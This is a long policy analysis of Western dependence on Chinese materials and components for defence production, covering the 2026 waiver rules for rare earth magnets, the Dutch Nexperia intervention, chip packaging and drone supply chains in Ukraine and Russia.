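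President Trump restricted both kinds on 20 July 2026 in Executive Order 14415, the White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026). The order accuses contractors of having neglected domestic production. From 1 January 2027 a contractor that wants a waiver must generally submit a plan that does four things:

1. It names the source of the forbidden material.
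2. It documents "exhaustive efforts" to buy compliant material, or shows that none was available.
3. It describes how the contractor will remove the forbidden material from its supply chain.
4. It sets a strict timeline for doing so.

For a national security waiver, the Pentagon can instead send a request to the president's national security adviser. A contractor can no longer claim that no compliant material exists just because it never tested and approved a domestic source. It must show that it is working on one and has invested enough in that work. White House adviser Peter Navarro described the old excuse as "we tried nothing and we're out of options" (Renshaw, 2026, *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*).

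Beyond magnets and metals, the order requires the Pentagon to write rules that make contractors replace any material or component from an "unreliable foreign supplier" as soon as possible if an alternative exists. Reliability depends on ownership, so a factory in Germany or Ohio would count as unreliable if its owner were under Chinese control. Steptoe notes that the replacement need not come from the United States or an ally. A contractor that fails to find a replacement could lose its contract.

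Under the order's supply chain mapping rules, contractors would also have to report significant risks within 15 days of checking their suppliers and submit a plan to correct them within 45 days. Steptoe warns that contractors may not know where the raw materials in commercial parts came from, and that passing on third-party data increases the risk of liability for false statements. The error rates of commercial mapping tools make that risk substantial.

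The limits on waivers start on 1 January 2027, but the Pentagon has until mid-January to produce its mapping guidance and another 90 days to issue regulations. Contractors will therefore have to name their forbidden sources before the system for finding them exists. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the order also brings no new money and sets no quantities for the government to buy.

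The Pentagon has told contractors that it will keep issuing waivers after the 1 January deadline, Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed the story in *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026). Contractors will have to prove that they have tried every means of finding the material in the United States and set a strict timetable for leaving Chinese sources, according to 吳 (2026), in *五角大廈擬放寬中製關鍵礦產豁免 美稀土概念股重挫 9%*. The White House is expected to keep significant influence over the decisions and may attach further conditions.

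These conditions closely resemble those in the July order, so the Pentagon has not abandoned the policy. Investors had apparently expected something stricter. 吳 reports that shares in MP Materials fell by as much as 7 per cent during the day and those in USA Rare Earth by as much as 9 per cent. Other news may have contributed, but the falls are consistent with the worry that waivers take customers away from new American producers.

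### Paying for new supply

A ban forces contractors to look for another source but does not pay for one. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with MP Materials does, through a loan, a shareholding and a price floor. The floor guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium, the mixture of two rare earths that goes into most magnets. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. At a market price of $60 and an output of 6,000 tonnes a year, the cost is:

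annual payment = ($110 − $60) × 6,000,000 kg = $300 million

The bill falls to $120 million if the market price rises to $90, and to zero at $110 or above. The bill rises to $420 million if the price drops to $40.

Price floors protect new mines and refineries from falls in the market price, which can ruin a producer even when its operation works well. The United States has not mined tungsten commercially since 2015, when cheaper imports undercut domestic producers, and lenders have to consider that the same could happen to a rare earth project.

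The weakness of a floor is that Chinese producers can raise its cost. They supply most of the market, so if they cut their prices by $10 a kilogram, the American government pays another $60 million a year in this example. But if they sold 20 times as much as MP, the cut would lose them $1.2 billion in revenue. The floor is therefore fairly safe against a deliberate price war, but less safe against a long glut, which would push prices down anyway.

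A price floor also needs a market price that both sides accept, which is hard to establish for metals that few companies trade. The Trump administration planned to use a Pentagon AI program called OPEN to help set reference prices for germanium, gallium, antimony and tungsten, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Eyes Pentagon AI Program for Critical Minerals Pricing* (2026). If support payments depended on such a price, an estimate $5 too low would add $30 million a year to the payment in the example above.

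The Pentagon has also turned to stockpiling. In October 2025 it was looking to buy up to $1 billion of critical minerals. On 30 September 2026 it established FORTRESS America, a programme to store minerals, fuel and munitions inside the United States so that the armed forces could keep fighting if sabotage or cyberattacks stopped factories at home. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, compared its scale to Cold War stockpiling. Clark named tungsten as one of the priorities, but Lin writes that even a $2 billion tungsten deal will take years to fill the reserve. Because the market is so tight, stockpiling also leaves less material for manufacturers.

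Contractors may also be able to buy from Project Vault, a separate national minerals reserve financed with loans from the government's Export-Import Bank. The July order does not restrict these purchases, but Steptoe cautions that it does not exempt them from the 2018 law either. If the reserve held tungsten from China, a contractor that bought it could still break the ban.

Some of the new supply will have to come from abroad. According to *America's path to breaking off China's critical minerals*, the administration launched FORGE in February 2026 as a group of countries that mine, process or finance critical minerals and want to depend less on China. FORGE essentially replaced a Biden-era partnership.

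### A strict ban or more waivers?

Supporters of a strict ban argue that nobody will build a refinery without customers. Abigail Hunter of SAFE, an American energy security group, said that the success of minerals projects "starts and ends with demand", and welcomed the July order for connecting government-backed supply with Pentagon purchases. There is some evidence that the deadline has changed what companies do, as Congress wanted. Because of the 2027 rule, the magnet maker Arnold planned to have a fully compliant supply chain for both main types of magnet by mid-2026, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Arnold Magnetic Technologies Prepares for DFARS Compliance Updates*, though this was the company's own announcement.

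Price is rarely a good reason for a waiver. If a missile contains two kilograms of magnets and compliant ones cost $200 a kilogram more, the missile becomes $400 more expensive, a trivial sum for a weapon that may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Christopher Tang of UCLA's business school argues in IndustryWeek's *Supply-Chain Restrictions for Defense Contractors Should Be Phased in, Not Rushed* (2026) that the American ban on Chinese materials will hurt the country's defence production in the coming years. The Pentagon is pressing Lockheed Martin, Boeing and others to build weapons much faster, and many of those weapons still depend on Chinese materials. Missile makers cannot deliver without magnets, however much they are willing to pay for them. The Oregon Group reports that the minerals analyst Chris Berry told Reuters the necessary infrastructure would take "many more years" to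 build.

The national figures do not show how wide the gap is for weapons alone. The Oregon Group points out that the 48,000 tonnes of demand covers the whole American market. If defence accounted for 5 per cent of it, weapons makers would need 2,400 tonnes a year, about half the capacity that American companies expect to have by the end of 2026. A strict ban could then work quite soon if tonnage were the only constraint. But a missile needs a particular magnet that has passed its tests, often containing dysprosium or terbium, and a plant that makes magnets for cars cannot simply supply it.

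Even without waivers, the American ban would not create enough demand to fill the new magnet plants. If weapons makers bought 2,400 tonnes, the plants would still have to sell more than half of their output to civilian customers, who may legally buy Chinese magnets. The plants therefore also need price floors, or civilian buyers who will pay extra for a secure supply.

Waivers with conditions are therefore the more sensible policy, as long as the Pentagon enforces the conditions. Stopping missile production to create demand for plants that cannot yet supply the right magnets would reduce the supply of weapons for little later gain. A waiver does the most harm when a contractor can renew it every year without ordering anything from a new producer. The Pentagon could prevent this by accepting a plan only if the contractor had signed a contract to buy from a new plant once its magnets passed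 their tests. That would keep weapons in production and give the plant an order to show its lenders.

The July order does not require such contracts, nor does it limit the length or number of waivers the Pentagon may grant. It requires a report every six months on the continued use of waivers and the progress of the contractors' plans. The first report is due to the national security adviser on 20 January 2027, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

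## Chips made abroad: Taiwan's factories and the Dutch seizure of Nexperia

Chips, like magnets, go through several stages of production, and the United States is weakest at the last ones. The Pentagon estimates, according to GAO's audit, that 88 per cent of chip production and 98 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas. These figures cover the whole chip market, not just the chips in weapons. If both measure the same output, the United States makes 12 per cent of the world's chips but packages only 2 per cent. Even if American packaging plants handled only American chips, five out of six chips made in the United States would still go abroad for packaging.

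### The newest chips and the cheapest

Weapons need two different kinds of chip. Advanced chips contain billions of transistors and do heavy computing, such as running AI models or picking out a target in radar signals. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design many of them, but Taiwan makes most of the world's supply. Its largest foundry, TSMC, had about 70 per cent of the global foundry market in 2025, according to the Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026). That market excludes companies that make chips to their own designs, so TSMC's share of all chips is smaller. Still, few other factories could take over its most advanced work. A Chinese blockade of the island could stop deliveries even if every factory were undamaged.

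Older, cheaper chips, often called legacy or foundational chips, do simple jobs such as switching a current or protecting a circuit from voltage spikes. Almost every electronic device contains them, from washing machines to missiles. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that China is adding so much capacity for these chips that it could drive other producers out of business. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) argues that Beijing has already shifted its contest with Washington from advanced technology to cheap but vital components.

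Armed forces have little influence over the markets for advanced or cheap chips. The Pentagon directly bought an average of $260 million of microcircuits a year in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 0.05 per cent of the world chip market. Most military chips arrive inside equipment that contractors buy, but defence is a small customer even when those are counted. For advanced chips, the Pentagon competes for factory time with companies that order processors by the million. Cheap chips sell for so little that even a large military order will not persuade a manufacturer to keep an old production line open, since a million parts at two cents each bring in only $20,000.

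A country with a strong chip industry may still depend on foreign chips for defence. South Korea has two of the world's largest memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, yet it imports 99 per cent of the chips in its defence sector, according to AI-RADAR's *The Fragility of South Korea's Defense Chip Supply Chain*. The article does not give a source or method for the figure, so the exact number deserves little weight. Heavy dependence is plausible, though, because factories built to make memory for phones and data centres cannot simply switch to making the specialised chips used in radars and missiles.

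### The order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, makes cheap chips. It says it ships more than 110 billion products a year (Nexperia, 2026). Its revenue is about $2 billion, so the average product sells for less than two cents.

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to China for packaging. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant there, in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). It also had smaller packaging plants in Wuxi, Malaysia and the Philippines.

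In December 2024 the US government put Wingtech on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a hard-to-get licence to supply it. In September 2025 the government extended the restriction to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) explains that the restriction then covered Nexperia, which Wingtech owned.

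The Dutch government acted on 30 September, a day after the American extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025). The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. The minister could block or reverse company decisions. The state took no shares and ordinary production could continue, although newspapers called this a seizure.

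In a separate case, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. It appointed a temporary director and put all but one of the shares under an administrator's control. A Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes while the case lasts, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

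The Dutch government's motives are in dispute. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly transferring production assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Tan points to court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang. Both explanations may be true. The court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, under the threat of sanctions, and had restricted the powers of European managers. The government, worried about losing the technology, therefore had its own reasons to act, and the American rule made the matter urgent.

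China responded with an export control that stopped finished chips from leaving the country. It applied only to Nexperia's sites in China and their subcontractors. Chinese authorities also told the company's employees there to ignore orders from the Netherlands, according to Tan.

### Shortages at the carmakers

Nexperia's chips control airbags, lights and power systems in cars. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to stop production within days (Transport Topics, 2025). Honda had already suspended production in Mexico, with no firm date for a restart (Saha, 2025).

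Companies coped better if they had stocks or another supplier. Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another chipmaker, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. Nissan had enough chips to last until the first week of November, but admitted it lacked "a complete view" of its lower-tier suppliers. It then cut output at its plant in Kyushu, Japan, by 900 vehicles in one week and planned to cut another 1,400 the next, DIGITIMES reported. The shortage also disrupted three plants run by the car parts maker Bosch. In Braga, Portugal, about 2,500 of the plant's 3,300 employees had their hours changed or went on unpaid leave.

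A two-cent chip could stop a car factory because a replacement from another company had to pass the car maker's reliability tests first. Weapons makers face the same delay, and their tests are often stricter. But the reported stoppages were in the car industry, and weapons plants use far fewer of these chips, so a modest stock would last them longer.

The shortage eased after Trump and Xi agreed a truce that suspended China's October rules on rare earths and delayed the American rule on subsidiaries by a year. On 1 November China announced that it would ease its controls on Nexperia. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November and called China's steps "a show of goodwill". European carmakers still did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to Tan.

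### Why neither side could make a chip alone

Both governments had relaxed their measures within two months, but Nexperia remained split. The state-run China Daily reported in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) that Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October. Just Auto reported that the headquarters cited unpaid bills. Nexperia also accuses the managers of its Chinese companies of refusing wafers on normal commercial terms, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals. Chinese companies use these seals to approve contracts and payments, so whoever holds a company's seal can act in its name.

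Control of a company in one country does not give control of a production stage in another. The Dutch court could change who voted Nexperia's shares, but it could not make managers in Dongguan obey the new director. Wingtech, which controlled the packaging plants, could not order the factories in Hamburg or Manchester to send them wafers.

A simplified example shows the effect on output. Suppose that Nexperia's European fabs make enough wafers for 100 chips, and that its Chinese plants package 70 of these and its other plants 30. As with magnets, the weaker stage limits what each half can make:

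| | Wafers for | Packaging for | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dutch-controlled half | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Chinese-controlled half | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Total output falls from 100 to 30 even though no factory has closed. The Dutch half already has more wafers than it can package, so it needs packaging plants, and another European fab would not help. The Chinese half is short of wafers.

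The Dutch intervention kept the European fabs and their technology out of Wingtech's control, as intended, but it also set off the kind of shortage that the law exists to prevent. Doing nothing carried risks too, since the American rule would still have applied and the transfers might have continued. A government considering such an order should first work out which production stages it could keep running immediately afterwards and, if time allows, build up stocks or reserve packaging capacity elsewhere.

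Tan calls for allies to respond to this kind of pressure together. If China blocked exports of one ally's chips, for example, they would all restrict exports of goods China needs, such as machine tools and aircraft manufacturing components. The threat could deter China because the United States and the EU together buy over 30 per cent of its exports. But Tan acknowledges that it works only if every ally carries it out, and countries with enough chips would have to accept Chinese retaliation to help one without. Washington gave its allies little chance to prepare for a new US rule in 2025, so they have reason to doubt that it would take such a risk for them.

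### Two halves in late 2026

Each half of Nexperia has spent the past year replacing the production stage it lost. The Chinese half turned to Chinese wafer manufacturers and announced its first small batches in March 2026. It says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in the 11 months after the Dutch order. If Dongguan's 70 per cent share is measured by number of chips, that plant would previously have shipped about 70 billion in 11 months. In September the head of the Chinese business said Dongguan was still recovering, and expected the three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

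Nexperia's Dutch half is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Its revenue was $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3 per cent from the second (Evertiq, *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units*, 2026). That is still about a quarter below the whole group's quarterly average in 2024. In its 2025 accounts, the company recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

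The lawsuits have multiplied. In August a court in Dongguan froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business in a case where Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

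Dutch and Chinese courts are now issuing orders in the Nexperia dispute that the other side can ignore at home. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

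The officials the Dutch court appointed may look for new investors but deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. Wingtech says they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority share in the rest. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, believes the halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), but he also said the Dutch business has gained from customers who want a supply chain independent of China. If both halves keep investing in replacements, they will need each other less.

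### Which stages the remedies cover

Governments have several ways to make chip supply safer, but most of them cover only part of the production chain.

| Remedy | Stage it covers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited trusted suppliers | Design, fabrication, packaging or testing, depending on the firm's accreditation | Most commercial chips in weapons come from other suppliers |
| American subsidies | Mainly fabrication | Packaging, especially of cheap chips |
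| Tariffs on Chinese chips | Finished chips at the border | Chips inside imported equipment |
| European Chips Act | Mainly fabrication | Packaging in Asia |
| Stocks of parts | Every stage, until the stock runs out | New designs and unknown parts |

The Pentagon accredits trusted suppliers partly to guard against hidden functions in chips, but they also give it a domestic source. GAO found that it bought over $400 million of microcircuits from them in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 to meet needs that commercial parts could not. That averages about $80 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of a $10 billion fab, so the suppliers have to use factories that commercial customers pay for. Those factories can also have foreign owners. IBM, long the Pentagon's main trusted chipmaker, sold its plants in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. The plants stayed in the United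 States, where American authorities could still enforce their rules.

Subsidies have brought some advanced fabrication to the United States. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona fab in late 2024, and in 2025 Intel started making chips with its newest process in the same state. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paying partly with money meant for a secure domestic source of military chips. Some other subsidised projects have fallen behind schedule.

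The United States doubled its tariff on Chinese chips to 50 per cent in January 2025. That December it announced a further tariff on older types of Chinese chips, but set the rate at zero until June 2027. A 50 per cent tariff adds one cent to the price of a two-cent part, too little to affect a weapons maker's choice. It may matter to civilian manufacturers that buy billions of parts, and their orders keep factories outside China open. But a tariff on chips does not apply to a Chinese chip inside a finished device from Vietnam or Mexico.

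The European Chips Act of 2023 set a target for the EU to hold 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030. The EU's auditors pointed out in 2025 that the European Commission expected only 11.7 per cent. The Dutch government supports a second act, but Nexperia's problem in 2025 was not a lack of European fabs.

### Has packaging followed fabrication home?

Packaging has only begun to return to the United States. Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in 2024, but when TSMC's Arizona fab started making AI chips, it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC has announced packaging plants in Arizona, and the American packaging company Amkor began building one there in October 2025, with production due in 2028. Until such plants open, a blockade of Taiwan could also cut off chips made in Arizona.

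Nexperia, which makes cheap chips, is replacing its packaging capacity in China by adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, where it already has plants, rather than in Europe. This protects its customers from another Chinese export ban, but not from a war that closes Asian shipping routes.

Packaged chips need a printed circuit board to hold and connect them, and China makes roughly half of the world's boards. Losing that supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including defence, according to the USCC. Making and packaging chips domestically would not prevent this.

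### Stocks of old parts

Weapons stay in service for decades, while manufacturers may stop making a chip after a few years. Armed forces and contractors therefore often make a last large purchase before production ends, or buy from firms that specialise in discontinued parts. The same method can protect them against a foreign cut-off, and for cheap chips it costs very little. Suppose a missile contains 500 parts at two cents each, and a factory builds 1,000 missiles a year:

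five years' stock = 500 × $0.02 × 1,000 × 5 = $50,000

Even if military versions cost 100 times as much, the stock would cost $5 million, far less than a packaging plant. It would also have lasted many times longer than the worst of the Nexperia shortage.

Stockpiling works less well for advanced chips than for cheap ones, because advanced chips cost much more and become outdated sooner. A processor stored today for an AI system may be too slow for the software in use five years from now. For these chips, new fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan are worth their high cost. For cheap chips, the main difficulty is knowing which ones to store, since a prime contractor may not learn that it needs a particular two-cent part until deliveries stop.

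## Drone parts in Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Small military drones are made almost entirely of cheap commercial parts, the kind that armed forces find hardest to trace. China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones and their components, according to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a research paper for RUSI. By 2024 Ukraine and Russia were using hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so both needed a constant supply of parts.

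### Inside a small drone

The typical attack drone in this war is the FPV (first-person view) drone, whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. It usually has four motors, each turning a propeller. A circuit board called the flight controller uses the pilot's radio commands and readings from motion sensors to calculate how fast each motor should turn. A speed controller then feeds the motors current from the battery, while a second radio sends the video back. Some drones also carry a thermal camera for night flying. A few have an AI processor, a small computer that recognises a target in the camera image and can keep steering towards it after jamming cuts the radio link.

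China's control is strongest over materials such as rare earth magnets. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of them, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Dependence on China is harder to spot in flight controllers assembled in Ukraine. *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Kyiv military think tank Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian industry association, found that these controllers still use a Chinese chip, the AT7456E, to overlay speed and battery level on the pilot's video. No Western or Japanese company makes an equivalent, because the market is too small.

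| Part | China's position | Cost or difficulty of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Motor magnets | About 90% of world output (CSIS) | Up to ten times the price (Tollast) |
| Battery cells | Two-thirds of lithium processing and over 70% of graphite anode material (CSIS) | Ukraine assembles battery packs but imports the cells (Snake Island Institute) |
| Flight and speed controllers | A Chinese brand, SpeedyBee, long dominated the Ukrainian market (Tollast) | Over $180 for a pair that meets American rules, against $70 (Tollast) |
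| Power transistors | Chinese suppliers charge $0.20–0.30 (Snake Island Institute) | $1–1.50 from American or German makers (Snake Island Institute) |
| Thermal camera | About 90% of those sold in Ukraine (Snake Island Institute) | Lenses need germanium, which China also dominates (Tollast) |
| Video radio | Chinese firms make the cheapest chips (Tollast) | Up to ten times the price for Taiwanese buyers (Tollast) |
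| AI processor | The Chinese Orange Pi is a cheap alternative to Western boards (Tollast) | Western boards are available, but Russia cannot buy them openly |

An expensive magnet hardly changes the price of a missile, but part prices matter more for FPV drones, some of which cost less than $500. The more expensive pair of controllers alone would add $110, or more than a fifth, to the price of a $500 drone. Scale explains much of the price difference. A hobbyist can build a drone motor by hand, but the head of the American company Unusual Machines told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at a competitive cost.

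### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, for selling drones to Taiwan. Skydio's only customer there was the National Fire Agency, according to the company's chief executive, Adam Bry, in *China's Sanctions on Skydio*. The company already built its drones in the United States and had moved most of its component supply, except batteries, out of China. DIGITIMES reported that the batteries came from a single supplier, a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK in Dongguan, and that Chinese authorities ordered it to stop supplying Skydio before the company had found another. The authorities could do this despite the supplier's Japanese ownership because the plant was in China.

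Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries but expected no new source until the spring of 2025, so it rationed them to one per drone to keep delivering drones. If a customer would normally get three, the same stock supplies three times as many drones, but each crew can fly only a third as long before recharging. Rationing therefore moved much of the shortage from Skydio to its customers, which included emergency services and armed forces. Ukraine had asked for thousands of Skydio's X10 drones before the sanctions, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*.

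Bry called the sanctions an attempt to eliminate the leading American drone company. If so, they failed.

### Ukraine's struggle to replace Chinese parts

In 2022, 97 per cent of the drones Ukraine imported came from China. China banned exports of larger long-range drones to both Ukraine and Russia in June 2023, and that September it began requiring licences for exports of drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. In September 2024 it extended the controls to flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and ordinary cameras.

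Chinese parts kept arriving, but later and often at a higher price. Of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute questioned in 2025, 12 reported delayed deliveries from China. Some components had tripled in price by February 2024. Many companies now buy through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, put the extra cost of this route at only 1 to 2 per cent and considered the delays a bigger problem.

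Ukrainian production kept growing despite China's controls, partly because manufacturers replaced the parts they could. Ukraine assembled around 600,000 FPV drones in 2023 and aimed to buy 4.5 million in 2025. *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China’s Industry* (Супрун, 2025) reports on a joint study by the Snake Island Institute and IRON, a group of Ukrainian defence companies. The study found that Ukrainian firms made 85 per cent of frames and housings and 50 to 70 per cent of communication and control equipment, but no more than 25 per cent of motors, flight controllers and thermal cameras. They made almost no daytime cameras or digital video transmitters.

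Customs data may overstate how fast Ukraine is moving away from Chinese drone parts. They show China's share of Ukraine's imported drone parts falling from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (Kullab, 2026) reports a share of 28 per cent for the first eight months of 2026. But many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Ukraine could also be importing more Chinese parts despite the smaller share, because its total imports of drone parts grew almost eightfold in value in 2024 alone.

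Individual companies have gone further. Vyriy once relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components and now gets 70 to 80 per cent of them from Ukraine, Babenko told Kullab. Several Ukrainian companies build drones with no Chinese components at all, according to the defence news site Defence24. Such claims usually cover the parts a drone maker buys, not the magnets or metals inside them. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes the ability to build drones without Chinese components as insurance, since Ukraine cannot yet mass-produce them. It reports that a Chinese motor costs about $70 and a Ukrainian equivalent about $150. At 9,000 drones a day, that difference would add $720,000 to daily costs even if each drone needed only one motor.

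Switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount, according to Oleksandr Yakovenko of the drone maker TAF Industries. With a fixed budget, a 60 per cent price rise alone would cut purchases by 37.5 per cent. Any further loss would have to come from shortages of parts such as thermal sensors. Europe makes about 600,000 of these sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million, so Europe's entire output would meet only 15 per cent of Ukrainian demand.

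Ukraine's tax rules also favour Chinese parts. Drone makers pay no VAT or customs duty on imported components, but Ukrainian component makers pay both on their raw materials. Супрун reports that this often makes Ukrainian components 10 to 20 per cent more expensive. Equal tax treatment would be a cheap way to help local producers. IRON's co-founder, Yuriy Lomikovsky, opposes a compulsory minimum share of Ukrainian parts for fear that it would leave the army short of drones.

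The European Union, which lends Ukraine money for weapons, has accepted that some Chinese parts are unavoidable. In July 2026 it let Ukraine spend part of a €6 billion loan payment on Chinese drone components, according to BlackSeaNews' *FT*, which relays a Financial Times report. The European Commission's *Commission disburses another €1.71 billion to Ukraine* (2026) lists a decision that approves exceptions for drones.

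Complete Chinese drones also posed a risk because the manufacturer controlled their software, and its decisions could endanger pilots even while deliveries continued. Early in the war Ukraine relied heavily on drones from the Chinese company DJI. Their software broadcast a signal that DJI's AeroScope receiver could use to locate the pilot, and Russian forces could exploit it. DJI said that nobody could turn the signal off, but Ukrainian programmers eventually got round it by altering the drones' software. In March 2022 users complained that a DJI update prevented them from undoing later updates.

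### Russia's Western chips and Chinese factories

Western governments restrict chip sales to Russia, and Ukrainian investigators take captured drones apart to see how well the restrictions work. Kohanets reports in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report* that Ukraine's military intelligence found 60 to 65 per cent of the components in recovered wreckage were Chinese, followed by American and Swiss ones. Frontelligence reports in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* that Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone contains at least 41 Chinese components. The Chinese share rose sharply after production moved from Iran to Russia.

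Russian drones still contain Western chips. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just X-rayed Russia’s $100,000 drone* (2026) describes a newer Russian drone that detects and tracks targets with AI. Its flight controller uses microcontrollers from the European company STMicroelectronics that were made in China and Taiwan. Investigators may count such a chip as European or Chinese, depending on whether they go by the brand or the factory. This matters for export controls because a European chip made in China can reach a Russian buyer without passing through European customs.

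Russia also obtains AI processors. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer from the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese-made circuit board inside Russia's V2U attack drone. Nvidia sells these modules for robots and cameras, so a distributor has no obvious reason to suspect an ordinary order. Tollast notes that some Russian FPV drones use the Chinese Orange Pi instead.

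Re-export usually works through a chain of companies. A distributor sells chips legally to a trading company in a country that has not joined the sanctions. That company resells them, perhaps more than once, and the last buyer ships them to Russia. The manufacturer may know only the first customer. In April 2023 the United States sanctioned Aeromotus, a company in the United Arab Emirates that resold DJI products to Russian importers. But a new company can take over the trade, and payments can bypass Western banks. Many of the Chinese suppliers investigated in Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) were paid in national currencies through the Russian bank VTB.

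Russia can buy ordinary drone parts from China. In 2024 it imported more than 3.3 million motors from one company in Shenzhen, according to Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025), which relays documents from a Kyiv research centre. That is enough for about 825,000 four-motor drones. Chinese firms also sold at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024.

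Russian companies have also bought whole factories and production lines, and controls on components do little against buyers who can import the machines that make them. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the plant. In another case, Russians bought a manufacturer's production lines to move them to Russia. The manufacturer then offered Babenko motors with almost no wait, because its large Russian customer no longer needed them.

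### Do export controls deny an adversary its parts?

| Buyer | What it lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio | Batteries from its only supplier | Rationing, expected to last about half a year |
| Ukraine | Free access to Chinese drone parts | Delays, higher prices and partial substitution, while output grew |
| Russia | Direct purchases of Western chips | Re-exports, and a shift to Chinese parts and factories |

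None of these cut-offs halted production. Skydio had the least room to adapt because it was one company relying on a single source. Ukraine and Russia each had many manufacturers, many possible middlemen and a state willing to pay. Their experience is strong evidence that export controls do not keep ordinary electronics entirely out of an enemy's weapons.

They can still make the weapons more expensive. Suppose an army has a fixed budget and buys drones at $500 each, including a $50 chip. If controls triple the price of the chip, the drone costs $600:

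share of drones it can still afford = 500 ÷ 600 ≈ 83 per cent

The army then buys 17 per cent fewer drones, even though every chip it needs still arrives. The best evidence of such price rises comes from Ukraine, where manufacturers report them openly. It is harder to tell how much more Russia pays. Competition between the two armies also pushes up prices, so not every increase is due to controls.

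The gain may shrink as buyers turn to other suppliers, just as China's rare earth controls prompted American spending on new mines and plants. A Chinese company, ArteryTek, now makes a rival to the STMicroelectronics processors common in flight controllers. A salesperson quoted in Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) said the jam-resistant antennas offered to Russia were almost entirely Chinese. Each replacement leaves Western governments with one fewer part to withhold. It also makes Russia more dependent on China, which weakens Moscow's position but gives the leverage to Beijing rather than the West.

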